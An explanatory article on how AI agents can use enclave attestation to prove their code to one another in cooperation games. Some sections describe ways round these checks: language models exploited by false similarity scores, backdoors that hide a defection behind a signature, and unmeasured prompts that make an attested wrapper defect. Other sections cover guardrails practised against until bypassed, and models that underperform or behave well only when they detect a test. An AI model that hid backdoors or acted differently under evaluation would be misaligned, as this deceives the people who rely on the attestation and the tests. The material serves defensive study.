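This problem can arise even when Alice and Bob run the same source code, if Alice uses an Intel chip and Bob an AMD one, because the two manufacturers calculate measurements differently. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for AI agents, describes a system called CrossGuard that lets Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP enclaves attest to each other.

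One solution is to put both programs into a single image and select the buyer or the seller at launch. Each side can then check that the measurements match, as before, and the report's data field can record the chosen role. But every copy has to include the code for both roles.

Alice and Bob could also keep the accepted measurements in a shared list that each program loads after the chip has measured the program. Imamura describes a platform called Decent that works this way. Each program ties its list to its attestation credential, and accepts another program only if that program's measurement is on the list and the two programs' lists are identical. If Bob secretly adds the defector's measurement to his copy, the lists differ and Alice's program defects. TDX and SEV-SNP reports have a field, set at launch and separate from the measurement, that can hold such a list's hash.

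Relying on a common signer takes less coordination. SGX reports identify the key of the developer who signed an enclave, so a program could accept anything signed with a particular key, but the key's owner could later sign a program that defects. Apache Teaclave's *Mutual Attestation* describes a narrower version, in which each program contains the public keys of outside auditors. The auditors review particular programs and sign their measurements, and the programs load these signed measurements when they run. This suits strangers, who need to agree only on which auditors to trust.

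Chen and Zhang's method needs no third party. SGX measures a program by computing a running hash over its pages, and every program in the group ends with the same table, which lists each member's hash up to the point where the table begins. To derive Bob's final measurement, Alice's program looks up his intermediate hash and continues the calculation over its own copy of the table. In tests, a table for up to 85 enclaves took 62 kilobytes, and deriving one measurement took about 22 microseconds. Rousseau and colleagues later modelled this method in their simplified processor, with two enclaves that attest to each other and compute different values, 42 and 43.

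Imamura's own solution uses Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938), which implies that a program can be written to use its own complete source code. Programs in a group can likewise be written to use one another's source code. Each program carries a compact template of the whole group, from which it reconstructs the other's source. It then builds that program and calculates its measurement. On AWS Nitro Enclaves, this took about seven seconds for a very simple program.

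Chen and Zhang's method lets Bob keep his source code private, because Alice's program needs only an intermediate hash. Imamura's method gives Alice the source code, and her program can confirm that Bob's program will check hers in return.

All these methods are for programs that have to recognise each other in advance. If Alice's program can receive Bob's source code when they meet, the circularity does not arise. Her program builds the source and compares the resulting measurement with the one in his report. The theory of program equilibrium assumes that a program has its opponent's real source code, and this check confirms that the code is real. To decide what to do, Alice's program could then look for a proof that Bob's program will cooperate, or simulate it.

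A language model might also read the other agent's code, and could understand it despite an extra space or a different programming language. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite one agent's code in response to another's. This method solved several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food on a grid. These tasks reward players for working together, so success on them is weak evidence that a language model would resist code written to deceive it.

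### Whoever proves first

A program that responds to any proven source code can be exploited. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, argued in an online discussion that an agent that can prove its program to others should first rewrite it to demand an unfair deal.

Suppose Bob attests a program that cooperates 40 per cent of the time if Alice's program always cooperates, and always defects if hers does not. Alice, who has not yet chosen her program, earns 1.2 if she accepts these terms and 1 if she refuses. She accepts, and Bob earns 3.6.

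One reply was that this assumes Alice follows causal decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action with the best consequences and treats everything it cannot affect as fixed. Once Bob has proved his program, Alice cannot change it, so she takes the extra 0.2. But if she were disposed to refuse lopsided deals even when refusing left her worse off, and Bob knew this, he would expect to earn 1 from his demand, so he would have no reason to make it.

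Dai answered that Alice profits if Bob merely believes this about her, so he shouldn't take her word for it. Attestation would let her prove it. The matching program, for instance, defects against Bob's demanding program because their measurements differ. If Alice has irrevocably delegated her move to the matching program before Bob makes his demand, the demand is useless to him. So the advantage goes to whoever is bound first, and if both bind themselves to incompatible demands, each earns 1.

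Dai's remedy was a proof that requires both sides' consent. A trusted device would take a text from each side and confirm a match only if both texts were the prover's actual program. Bob could then confirm his program only to someone who had already submitted its text. Ordinary attestation doesn't have this restriction. A nonce from Alice lets her check that a report is recent, but Bob could instead use a public random value, such as the hash of the latest block on a blockchain, and publish his source code and report for anyone to check.

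Alice and Bob could instead commit to their measurements and then reveal them, as they did with moves earlier, so neither can choose a program in response to the other's. This works only if Alice can't switch programs after seeing Bob's.

### Similar but not identical

Similarity-based cooperation is meant for agents that behave alike but have different measurements, such as separately quantized copies of one neural network.

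In the model of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, a function called diff turns the two policies into the number d that an agent sees. With the threshold policies described earlier, which cooperate if d ≤ θ, each agent sees

d = |θ_A − θ_B| + Z

where Z is its own random noise, here spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose both thresholds are θ, somewhere between 0 and 1, and Bob lowers his by a small amount δ. The gap grows by δ, so Alice's agent becomes δ less likely to cooperate, which lowers Bob's payoff by 3δ. His own agent becomes 2δ less likely to cooperate, because its threshold has fallen and the number it receives has risen, and this raises his payoff by 2δ. Overall, his payoff falls by δ. Raising his threshold doesn't help him either, because that also widens the gap and makes Alice's agent less likely to cooperate.

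Every pair of equal thresholds in this range is therefore an equilibrium. At 1, both agents always cooperate, and at 1/2, they cooperate half the time and earn 2 each. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, they always defect, which is also an equilibrium. The equilibria also depend on the noise. If cooperating gave the other player only 2 and the noise followed a bell curve, neither agent could cooperate more than half the time in equilibrium.

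The paper's main theorem is that every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem is an equilibrium under some diff function. The proof only needs the function to return 0 if both principals submit the intended policies and 1 otherwise. For two matching programs, comparing measurements gives this signal, so the attested protocol above is a special case of similarity-based cooperation.

The theorem allows lopsided outcomes, but a second result rules many of them out. It applies to symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the running game. It also assumes that diff treats the players alike, that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than its own copy does, and that all pairs of very different policies look about equally different. Under these assumptions, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves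 on for both of them. Roughly, if Bob earned less than Alice, he could do better by submitting a copy of her policy. A similarity signal of this kind would therefore leave less room for Dai's unfair demands than full access to source code does.

The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way. They used a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection, and trained two networks in turn, each to maximize its own payoff against the other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A policy that cooperates only with similar policies helps only if the opponent has one too, so neither network gained by adopting one first.

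In 28 other runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage but unlearned some of that cooperation in the second, where 26 of the 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation, and the two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04. The researchers warn that training against random opponents may not teach a network to recognise a trained opponent that is uncooperative.

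### Language models and similarity scores

In those experiments, the difference signal came from the networks themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) studied how nine language models respond when a prompt simply states how similar the other player is to them, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. The researchers sampled each decision ten times. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's payoff was 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation.

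Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With one, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100 per cent, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The other three behaved differently:

- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score.
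- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 per cent, in 70 per cent of cases, and fell back to never cooperating above that.
- GPT-4o mixed both actions at every score and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. An agent that reasons this way might also assume that a player who doesn't copy it will defect. In the running game, at similarity b, it then expects 3b from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate if b is above 1/3. Kundu and colleagues develop an equilibrium concept from a similar idea, and in their game the cut-off is 1/2.

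This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. It fails under causal decision theory, because Alice's choice does not cause Bob's. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason causally, which explains why it defected even at 100 per cent.

Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The sources included tests of moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge, as well as random coin tosses and die rolls. Gemini and Claude cooperated when scores were high, even if they measured only the similarity of random sequences. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised these random scores as meaningless, but when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent.

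Real similarity scores also depended on who measured them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the models' answers differed so much that agents given scores based on them defected almost every time and earned 1.02 on average. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations on the same test, they rated themselves much more alike, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. With scores based on agreement about moral questions, the average payoff was 1.73.

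A high score can therefore raise payoffs when both agents believe it, but it also gives Bob an easy way to cheat. If Alice's agent runs on Gemini 3 Flash, he might only have to tell it that the two agents are 90 per cent similar and then defect. Kundu and colleagues warn against using unverifiable signals. For the score to be reliable, somebody has to compute it from the policies that will actually play, and it has to measure something that predicts their moves in this game. The experiments used small or cheap models. More capable ones may accept such scores less readily, but they would still need evidence to check them.

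### Comparing private policies inside an enclave

Attestation can provide the first kind of grounding. Alice and Bob agree on a comparison program, which runs in a TEE, ideally at a provider that neither controls. Each checks the program's attestation report and sends it a policy, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. The program hashes both policies, computes the similarity score and signs a statement containing the hashes and the score. Neither player sees the other's policy, and the hashes aren't circular, because the comparison program can be written without specifying which policies it will receive.

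*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites existing systems that use TEEs to certify measurements of private models' performance, fairness and safety. This takes less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement cryptographically without revealing anything else. Comparing two policies this way would be a modest extension.

Bob could still submit one policy for comparison and play with another. To prevent this, his agent's own attestation report must contain the same hash as the signed statement. More simply, the comparison program could give each policy the score, let it choose a move, and sign both moves.

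The score's reliability depends on how it measures similarity. Suppose the program tests both policies in 10,000 situations and counts how often they agree. Bob can train a copy of a cooperative policy to defect in only one of them, the game he is about to play with Alice. If Alice's policy is the unaltered original, the score is 99.99 per cent and her agent cooperates. Comparing the networks' weights is no safer, because a small change in weights can reverse a particular decision.

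A better test would use the decision the policies are about to make. That decision depends on the score, so the program can't simply collect it beforehand. But if scores are whole percentages, the program can present the actual game to each policy with each of the 101 possible scores and compare the answers. This would reveal a policy that cooperates at every score except the one it expects to receive, provided the program weights that score heavily enough. Even perfect agreement does not imply cooperation, since two policies that always defect also agree perfectly.

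The score can also reveal a private policy. If the policies are thresholds between 0 and 1 and the score is the exact gap between them, Bob can submit 0 and read Alice's threshold from the result. Adding noise makes this harder, but he could average out the noise over repeated submissions. The program should accept only one policy from each player per game and reject replacements after it releases the score.

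## Does knowing an agent's program tell you how it will act?

Two programs with equal measurements can make different moves. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", and note that a chip will correctly report the hash of a program that contains a back door. So Alice can misjudge what Bob's agent will do even if his report is genuine and comes from the right machine. The measurement may leave out something that determines the move, or the program may change after the chip measures it. Alice may also have the exact code but be unable to predict what it does, or the program may choose a move that never takes effect.

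### One measurement, two prompts

Suppose Alice and Bob both run the same attested wrapper, a small program that handles all of a language model's input and output. The chip measures the wrapper, which then reads a prompt from a file. The wrapper sends the model this prompt and both players' measurements, then signs the model's one-word answer. In her prompt, Alice tells the model to cooperate if the measurements match and to defect otherwise. The table shows the outcome for two prompts Bob might use.

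| Bob's prompt | Measurement in Bob's report | Alice's move | Bob's move | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooperate if the measurements match; otherwise defect" | 9c4e | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 |
| "Always defect" | 9c4e | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 4 |

Bob has not forged anything or lied about his program. Alice could have found the problem by reading the wrapper's source code, which shows that it loads a prompt the chip never measured. She can refuse to deal with such wrappers, or accept only those that put a hash of the prompt in the report.

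Other files can cause the same problem. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses Gramine, which runs ordinary applications inside SGX enclaves. Gramine distinguishes "trusted files", whose hashes become part of the measurement, from "allowed files", which the application may read without any check. If Bob lists his prompt as an allowed file, he can rewrite it without changing the measurement.

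An agent that searches the web or keeps notes on past dealings also takes in text that Bob may have written. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which an attested manifest lists the channels each component may use. The system blocks all other channels but doesn't restrict what passes through the listed ones.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues built a wrapper of this kind for a different purpose in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They wanted developers to be able to prove, without revealing their agent, that a public guardrail had checked its answer. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, answers and tool use, and blocks whatever breaks its rules.

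The wrapper and guardrail run in an AWS Nitro enclave, and the measurement covers both. The developer then loads the private agent as a secret input, which the measurement doesn't cover. For each answer, the wrapper obtains a report containing the measurement and a hash of the user's message and the answer. A user who verifies the report knows that the answer passed through the guardrail but not which agent wrote it. The test agents also called GPT-5.1 over the internet. The wrapper can confirm that it contacted the genuine service, but the user has to trust the provider to run the model it names. In one version, the report covers the answer but not the question, so a signed "cooperate" could come from any game.

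One simulated attack changed a line of the guardrail's code, another changed a byte of the report, and a third changed the answer shown to the user. Verification caught the first in all 10 trials and the other two in all 100 trials each. All three attacks tampered with the evidence or the measured code, so the results don't show whether an agent could get past a guardrail that is running correctly.

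The enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25 to 38 per cent slower, and each report took another tenth of a second. The enclave also needed a server that cost 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for an ordinary one.

The guardrails themselves made many mistakes. Llama Guard 3, which looks for harmful content, caught only 54 per cent of unsafe messages, and 41 per cent of the messages it flagged were safe. Loki, a fact-checking tool, caught 81 per cent of false claims, and 29 per cent of the claims it flagged were true.

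Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof of guardrail as proof of safety. Since the guardrail is open source, a malicious developer can practise on a copy until he finds a way past it. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might also bypass the guardrail, so they suggest that developers add only prompts and other material that cannot run as code. That would protect the guardrail, but it wouldn't help Alice, because the prompt "Always defect" is text and would still be allowed.

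### Changes after the measurement

Security engineers call it a "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem when something changes after it is checked but before it is used. A TEE stops outsiders from making such a change, but the program itself may load more software later.

*PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) addresses this for virtual machines on SEV-SNP by adding a monitor with higher privileges than the operating system. The monitor hashes program files and libraries before they can run, blocks any that its policy does not permit, and keeps a log that a verifier can check. Bob could still change the prompt, because a prompt is data rather than a program.

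The host can also alter data on disk after it is checked but before it is used. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore hashes each record of a large dataset when the program reads it, which took about 2.5 milliseconds per record. The same method would work for a prompt if the wrapper hashed the copy it was about to send to the model.

An attacker may be able to change what a program does without adding any code. If a program fails to check the length of a message, for example, a carefully written message can make it run pieces of its own code in an order the programmer never intended. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) points out that ordinary attestation misses such attacks because the code stays the same. Bob could plant the bug himself, hope Alice's auditors overlook it, and trigger it during the game.

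*C-FLAT* (2016) introduced control-flow attestation, which adds evidence of the path a program took through its code. Alice could then check that the matching program compared the measurements before it chose a move. But if Bob used a bug to change the stored payment from 3 to 0, the program would still follow the correct path and she would receive nothing. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) adds that she would also need ordinary attestation, since different instructions can produce different results along the same path.

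In *HPCCFA*, Pott, Wilke and colleagues (2026) built a version for enclaves that works on existing hardware. The processor counts events such as completed instructions, and a second enclave checks whether any legitimate path could produce those counts. The first enclave's output stays blocked until this check succeeds. The method never rejects a legitimate path, but its detection rate was low for long and complex stretches of code. Adding more checkpoints improves detection but slows the program.

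Control-flow attestation reveals little about a neural network's decision, because a typical network performs almost the same sequence of operations, with different numbers, whether it answers "cooperate" or "defect".

### Known code, unknown behaviour

Even if the program does not change and Alice knows all its inputs, she has no general method for working out its move from its code. Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. One such property is "cooperates when given the matching program as input".

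No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will cooperate. Given any program P, we can write a second program that runs P, ignores the result and then cooperates. The second program cooperates if and only if P eventually stops. A perfect test for cooperation would therefore show whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Some programs are predictable despite Rice's theorem. Anyone can see what the matching program will do, and Alice can predict a program with a fixed time limit by running it on the input it will receive, provided it makes no random choices. She could in principle try every input up to a certain length, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^5000 forms. For neural networks, the number of possible inputs is a greater obstacle than Rice's theorem.

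Even a few lines of code can surprise experts. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied two programs that search for proofs of up to k characters about each other:

- **CUPOD** ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.
- **DUPOC** ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

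When k is large, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other and two copies of DUPOC cooperate, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier. The researchers asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what two copies of DUPOC would do, and about 95 per cent wrongly predicted defection.

Löb's theorem explains this. Roughly, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Two copies of CUPOD meet this condition, because finding a proof that they will defect makes them defect. The proof therefore exists, and both copies find it and defect. The same argument shows that two copies of DUPOC cooperate.

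The outcome can also depend on k. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD cooperates if k is 10, because no proof is that short, and defects if k is a billion. If Bob's program read k from an unmeasured file, he could switch its move by changing one number.

For some pairings, Critch and colleagues could not determine the result. They conjectured, but did not prove, that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. Even with a perfect attestation of both programs, Alice might not know how they would act.

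### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Bob may also hide a defection on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can hide a backdoor in it. With a private key, the trainer can then change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

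The first construction uses digital signatures. Suppose Bob's policy takes a description of the game, including a reference number that Bob fills in, and returns "cooperate" or "defect". Bob signs the rest of the description and hides the signature in the reference number. The policy checks the signature and defects if it is valid. Alice can test the policy for years and never trigger this behaviour, because she can't produce a valid signature. The theorem applies to any classifier, but it assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, and that nobody can forge the signatures.

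Alice may be able to find the signature check if she has the network's weights. A second theorem describes backdoors that stay hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data, but only in two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The trainer uses the normal algorithm and data but chooses the supposedly random starting numbers so that they contain the backdoor. Finding it would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The theorem doesn't cover large language models, but a scanner could still miss a backdoor in one.

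Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on a more common method, in which an attacker adds mislabelled examples to the training data. If training on these examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this result. But Alice may have no examples if Bob uses his trigger only once, and the theorem doesn't cover backdoors that enter through the weights or the random numbers used in training.

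One remedy is for Alice to help choose the random numbers, for instance with Blum's coin toss. PAL*M can attest that a model came from particular data and training settings, which could include the agreed numbers. For GPT-2, a small language model, attestation added at most 6 per cent to the training time. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that checking the training works only when the trainer follows an agreed procedure. If Bob also designs the procedure, he can hide a backdoor elsewhere.

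### From the chosen move to the act

Bob's program must still send its move from his server. Asad and colleagues note that SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor stop a program at any time, and that no design can guarantee availability against someone who controls the power switch. PAL*M and HPCCFA also exclude such interference from the attacks they are designed to prevent.

A signature prevents Bob from replacing the move, but he can still drop or delay it. The fair-exchange methods described earlier limit what he can gain by dropping it.

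Bob can profit from delay when prices change. Suppose cooperating means selling Alice something at an agreed price. Bob can hold back his program's signed order for an hour and release it only if the market price has fallen. Alice can limit this by setting a short deadline in her challenge and rejecting any order that arrives later.

Some forms of cooperation consist of not doing something, so there is no action for an attested program to sign. For example, if Bob has promised not to undercut Alice's prices, his attested program can keep the promise while he undercuts her through another program.

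### Measuring the whole configuration

Alice can require Bob's report to cover everything that affects his agent's answer, including the prompt, the settings, the tools and any stored memory. PAL*M comes close to this for conversations. Its report includes hashes of the model, the latest question and the answer, as Omega's does, and also covers the tokenizer and the full conversation so far.

In a simulated session of 50 questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, attestation raised the total time from 227 to 256 seconds. Nearly all the extra time went on hashing the model, so a single attested answer took 43 seconds instead of 15. An agent that kept the model in protected memory could presumably hash it once and reuse the result.

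If Bob keeps his prompt private, Alice sees only its hash. Unless that hash matches the hash of her own prompt, she needs the text or some evidence from tests to predict how his agent will act.

### Attesting test results

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues use enclaves to prove how a model performed on a test. An auditor sends the enclave encrypted questions and scoring code, and the developer sends it an encrypted model. Neither sees the other's material, so the developer can't train the model on the questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions.

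Another enclave then serves the model to users. It checks that it has loaded the tested model. For each answer, it signs a statement linking the model, the user's prompt, the answer and the score. Alice could use this statement to confirm that the model that passed the test also chose the move.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on AWS enclaves, which cannot use GPUs. It produced fewer than 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. PAL*M avoids most of this overhead by using a GPU that supports confidential computing. Attesting a general-knowledge test of Llama 3.1 8B added about 12 seconds to a run of just under 8 minutes. Laminator attests other kinds of scores, such as fairness and accuracy on inputs designed to fool the model.

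### What a passed test implies about a new game

Suppose an auditor draws 500 games at random from the kind Alice expects to play, and Bob's agent cooperates in all of them. If the agent defected in a share p of such games, it would pass with probability

(1 − p)^500

which falls below 5 per cent when p is more than about 0.6 per cent. Alice can therefore be fairly confident that the agent would defect in no more than about 6 in 1,000 games drawn the same way.

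This estimate doesn't apply if Bob chooses the game or supplies part of the input, because he could then pick the one case in which his agent defects. The similarity scores discussed earlier have the same problem. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite work on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and a model could likewise cooperate only when it detects that it is being evaluated.

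Alice could ask the enclave to hide the real game at a random place among the 500 tests. If Bob's agent cannot tell which game is real, the chance that it defects in that game and cooperates in all the others is at most 1 in 501. For this to work, the agent must keep no memory between games, and Bob must have no way to mark the real one, such as a reference number that he fills in.

### Giving the move to a smaller program

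Alice can avoid most of these problems if a program that she fully understands makes Bob's move. Bob can still use a language model to negotiate, study her code and decide whether to play. But a small program holds the key to the account, compares the measurements and signs the payment of 3 if they are equal, whatever the language model outputs. Bob's prompt then has no effect on the move, so the attestation report doesn't need to cover it.

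A simple program also does better against opponents like DUPOC, which cooperate only if they can prove that the other agent will. Critch and colleagues point out that DUPOC may not cooperate with an agent whose code is tangled, even if that agent would have cooperated.

The small program can follow only exact rules, such as "cooperate if the measurements are equal." "Cooperate if Alice's agent seems fair" is too vague, and if the small program uses the language model to judge fairness, the move depends on the network again. In a game that allowed partial payments, Bob could compromise by having the small program pay Alice 2 whenever the measurements matched and letting the language model decide whether to add 1 more. Alice would then get at least 2 by cooperating, compared with 1 if both sides defected.

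## Does attesting one copy bind the principal behind it?

Suppose a small attested program makes Bob's moves, and Alice has read it and knows what it will do. Her evidence covers only that running copy. Bob can still start a second copy with different instructions, shut the first one down, or act himself. Whether this hurts Alice depends on what the attested copy controls.

Economists studied a similar problem long before TEEs existed, with managers, lawyers and sales staff in place of programs.

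### Secret orders to a delegate

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a player gains by hiring a delegate. One player proposes how to divide $6, either $5 for himself and $1 for the other player or the reverse. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. She would rather have $1 than nothing, so he offers her $1. But she could first hire a delegate whose contract pays only for rejecting the $1 offer or accepting the $5 offer. If the proposer can see this contract, he offers $5.

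The contract has to be visible and binding. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that if outsiders cannot see the contract, a game played through delegates has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the game without them. If Alice can't see the orders Bob gives his delegate, he can't influence her by changing them, so he gives whatever orders suit him best. In the running example, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so both delegates defect.

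Katz's result assumes that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard, and that the principal and agent value income and effort in the same way as each other. Katz thought these conditions typically don't hold. When they don't, clauses written to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the principal as a side effect. This exception probably matters less for software, which doesn't need to be paid.

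Later economists found more exceptions in games where players take turns. In the bargaining example, the proposer might see that the other player has hired a delegate but not see the contract. The proposer may then reason that nobody would pay a delegate to accept $1, and so offer $5. According to *Unobservable contracts as precommitments*, if both players can hire delegates in such games, secret contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) also describe cases where secret delegation helps even though the players could play the game themselves.

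None of this gives Alice and Bob a reason to cooperate. Even if Bob moved after seeing Alice's choice, he would always earn more by defecting, so mutual defection would still be the only Nash outcome.

Attestation makes one delegate's orders visible, which removes Katz's difficulty for that delegate. The difficulty returns if Bob can secretly send another in its place, or change the first one's orders. *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) shows that renegotiation can remove the benefit of delegating even if the original contract was public. Once the $1 offer has arrived, the responder and her delegate can both gain by cancelling the contract and accepting. The proposer foresees this and offers $1. Delegation can still help if something obstructs the renegotiation, such as the responder being unable to see which offer her delegate received.

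Updating a program is the equivalent of renegotiation. *Commitments with Third Parties* finds that a principal gains from an agent only if the principal can stop communicating with the agent or cut the agent off from the opponent. Alice should therefore check that the attested source code gives Bob no way to log in, load new orders or install a new version during the game.

### Commitments seen through noise

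A player who moves first can often gain by committing to an action that the second player sees. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that this advantage disappears if there is even a slight chance that the second player sees the wrong action.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested this with a game modelled on Bagwell's example. The leader and the follower each choose S or C, and the table gives the leader's payoff first.

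| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. If she sees his choice perfectly, he chooses S and earns 4.80. Now suppose her signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If she is certain that he chooses S, she treats a signal of C as an error and answers S anyway. He can then earn 6.40 by switching to C, so she was wrong to be certain. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, both choose C and he earns 3.20.

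Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's claim depends on excluding random choices. This game also has an equilibrium in which the leader chooses S 99 per cent of the time. The follower always plays S after a signal of S, and plays S about 49 per cent of the time after a signal of C. The leader then earns about 4.78, nearly as much as with perfect signals. Huck and Müller's student volunteers behaved more as Van Damme and Hurkens predict. By the fifth round, 19 of 20 leaders chose S when signals were wrong 1 per cent of the time, and 14 of 20 did when signals were wrong 10 per cent of the time.

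*The Fragility of Commitment* finds that if players are fully rational, a small cost to observe the leader's move undermines commitment as much as noise does, because a follower who is sure what she will see has no reason to pay to see it.

Both results concern a follower who can ignore the evidence or choose not to look at it. The matching program, however, always checks the report and acts on it, and Bob can confirm this from Alice's own attestation. If a forged report fooled her program one time in a hundred, Bob would average 1.03 by running a defector, compared with 3 for cooperating. Small errors therefore do little harm when both sides have bound themselves to act on the evidence, but Bob's freedom to use another copy is a more serious problem.

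### Old copies and clones

Bob may not need a different program, because he can misuse the attested one by restoring an earlier version of its saved data. Security researchers call this a rollback attack.

A TEE protects a program while it runs. When the program stops, it has to keep its records on an ordinary disk. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that someone can then replace them with an older version undetected. Encrypting the records before saving them doesn't prevent this, because the older version is correctly encrypted too. *Chimera* (2026) calls the missing guarantee state continuity, meaning that a program resumes in the state it was in when it stopped.

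If Bob runs the comparison program described earlier on his own server, he can get around its limit of one policy per player by restoring the records from before his submission and submitting another. With a payment program that keeps its own record of his balance, he could spend the same 3 twice.

Cloning means running several copies of the program at once. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* that SGX prevents Bob from copying an enclave's live memory, and that data saved on one machine can't be decrypted on another. But SGX doesn't limit how many enclaves he can start from the same file on one machine. These enclaves all have the same measurement and can decrypt one another's saved data, and neither Alice nor the chip can tell them apart.

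Briongos and colleagues examined 72 published SGX applications and found 14 that an attacker could exploit by cloning. Three of the 14 used a monotonic counter, a hardware counter that can only go up, and so were safe from rollback. Usually, the program increases the counter at every save and stores the new value with the data. When it restarts, it rejects data whose counter value is out of date.

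Their attack on BI-SGX, a system for computing on private research data, shows why a counter is not enough. A proposed fix numbered each saved item from a counter. Suppose the counter is at 10 and the attacker starts two clones. The first raises it to 11, and the attacker pauses that clone until the second has raised it to 12. Both then read the counter, get 12, and save different items under that number. If Alice and Bob's program filed policies this way, Bob could register both a cooperator and a defector as entry 12 and choose between them later.

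The table compares the defences.

| Defence | What it stops | What Alice has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic counter | Rollback, but not clones running at the same time | The counter hardware, which cloud servers with SGX lack |
| Outside service or shared ledger | Both, if the program checks with it at every important step | The service, or enough of the ledger's operators |
| Group of enclaves that keep counters for one another | Both, once the group is running | Whoever sets up the group, because its members can themselves be cloned at that stage |
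| Replicated storage | Rollback | That enough of the replicas hold current data |
| Clone detection through the processor's cache | Clones on one machine | Timing measurements made on Bob's machine |
| Checks in the TEE's firmware | Both | The firmware |

Of the 72 applications, 11 relied on a trusted third party, and 9 of those used a shared ledger. *No Forking Way* (2023) introduced cache-based detection of clones for programs that have no trusted third party. Each enclave fills a chosen part of the cache and measures whether anything displaces its data, as a clone would. The firmware checks come from *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), which is about chips for small devices. The checks need only a few dozen bytes of memory, but existing server chips would need new firmware to use them.

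Some defences can detect a rollback but not repair it. *Rollbaccine* (2025) notes that detection alone turns the attack into a denial of service, because the program will not run on old data and may be unable to recover the new data. Detection is often enough for Alice, since her program defects when Bob's does not answer, but it is not enough if Bob's program is holding her money.

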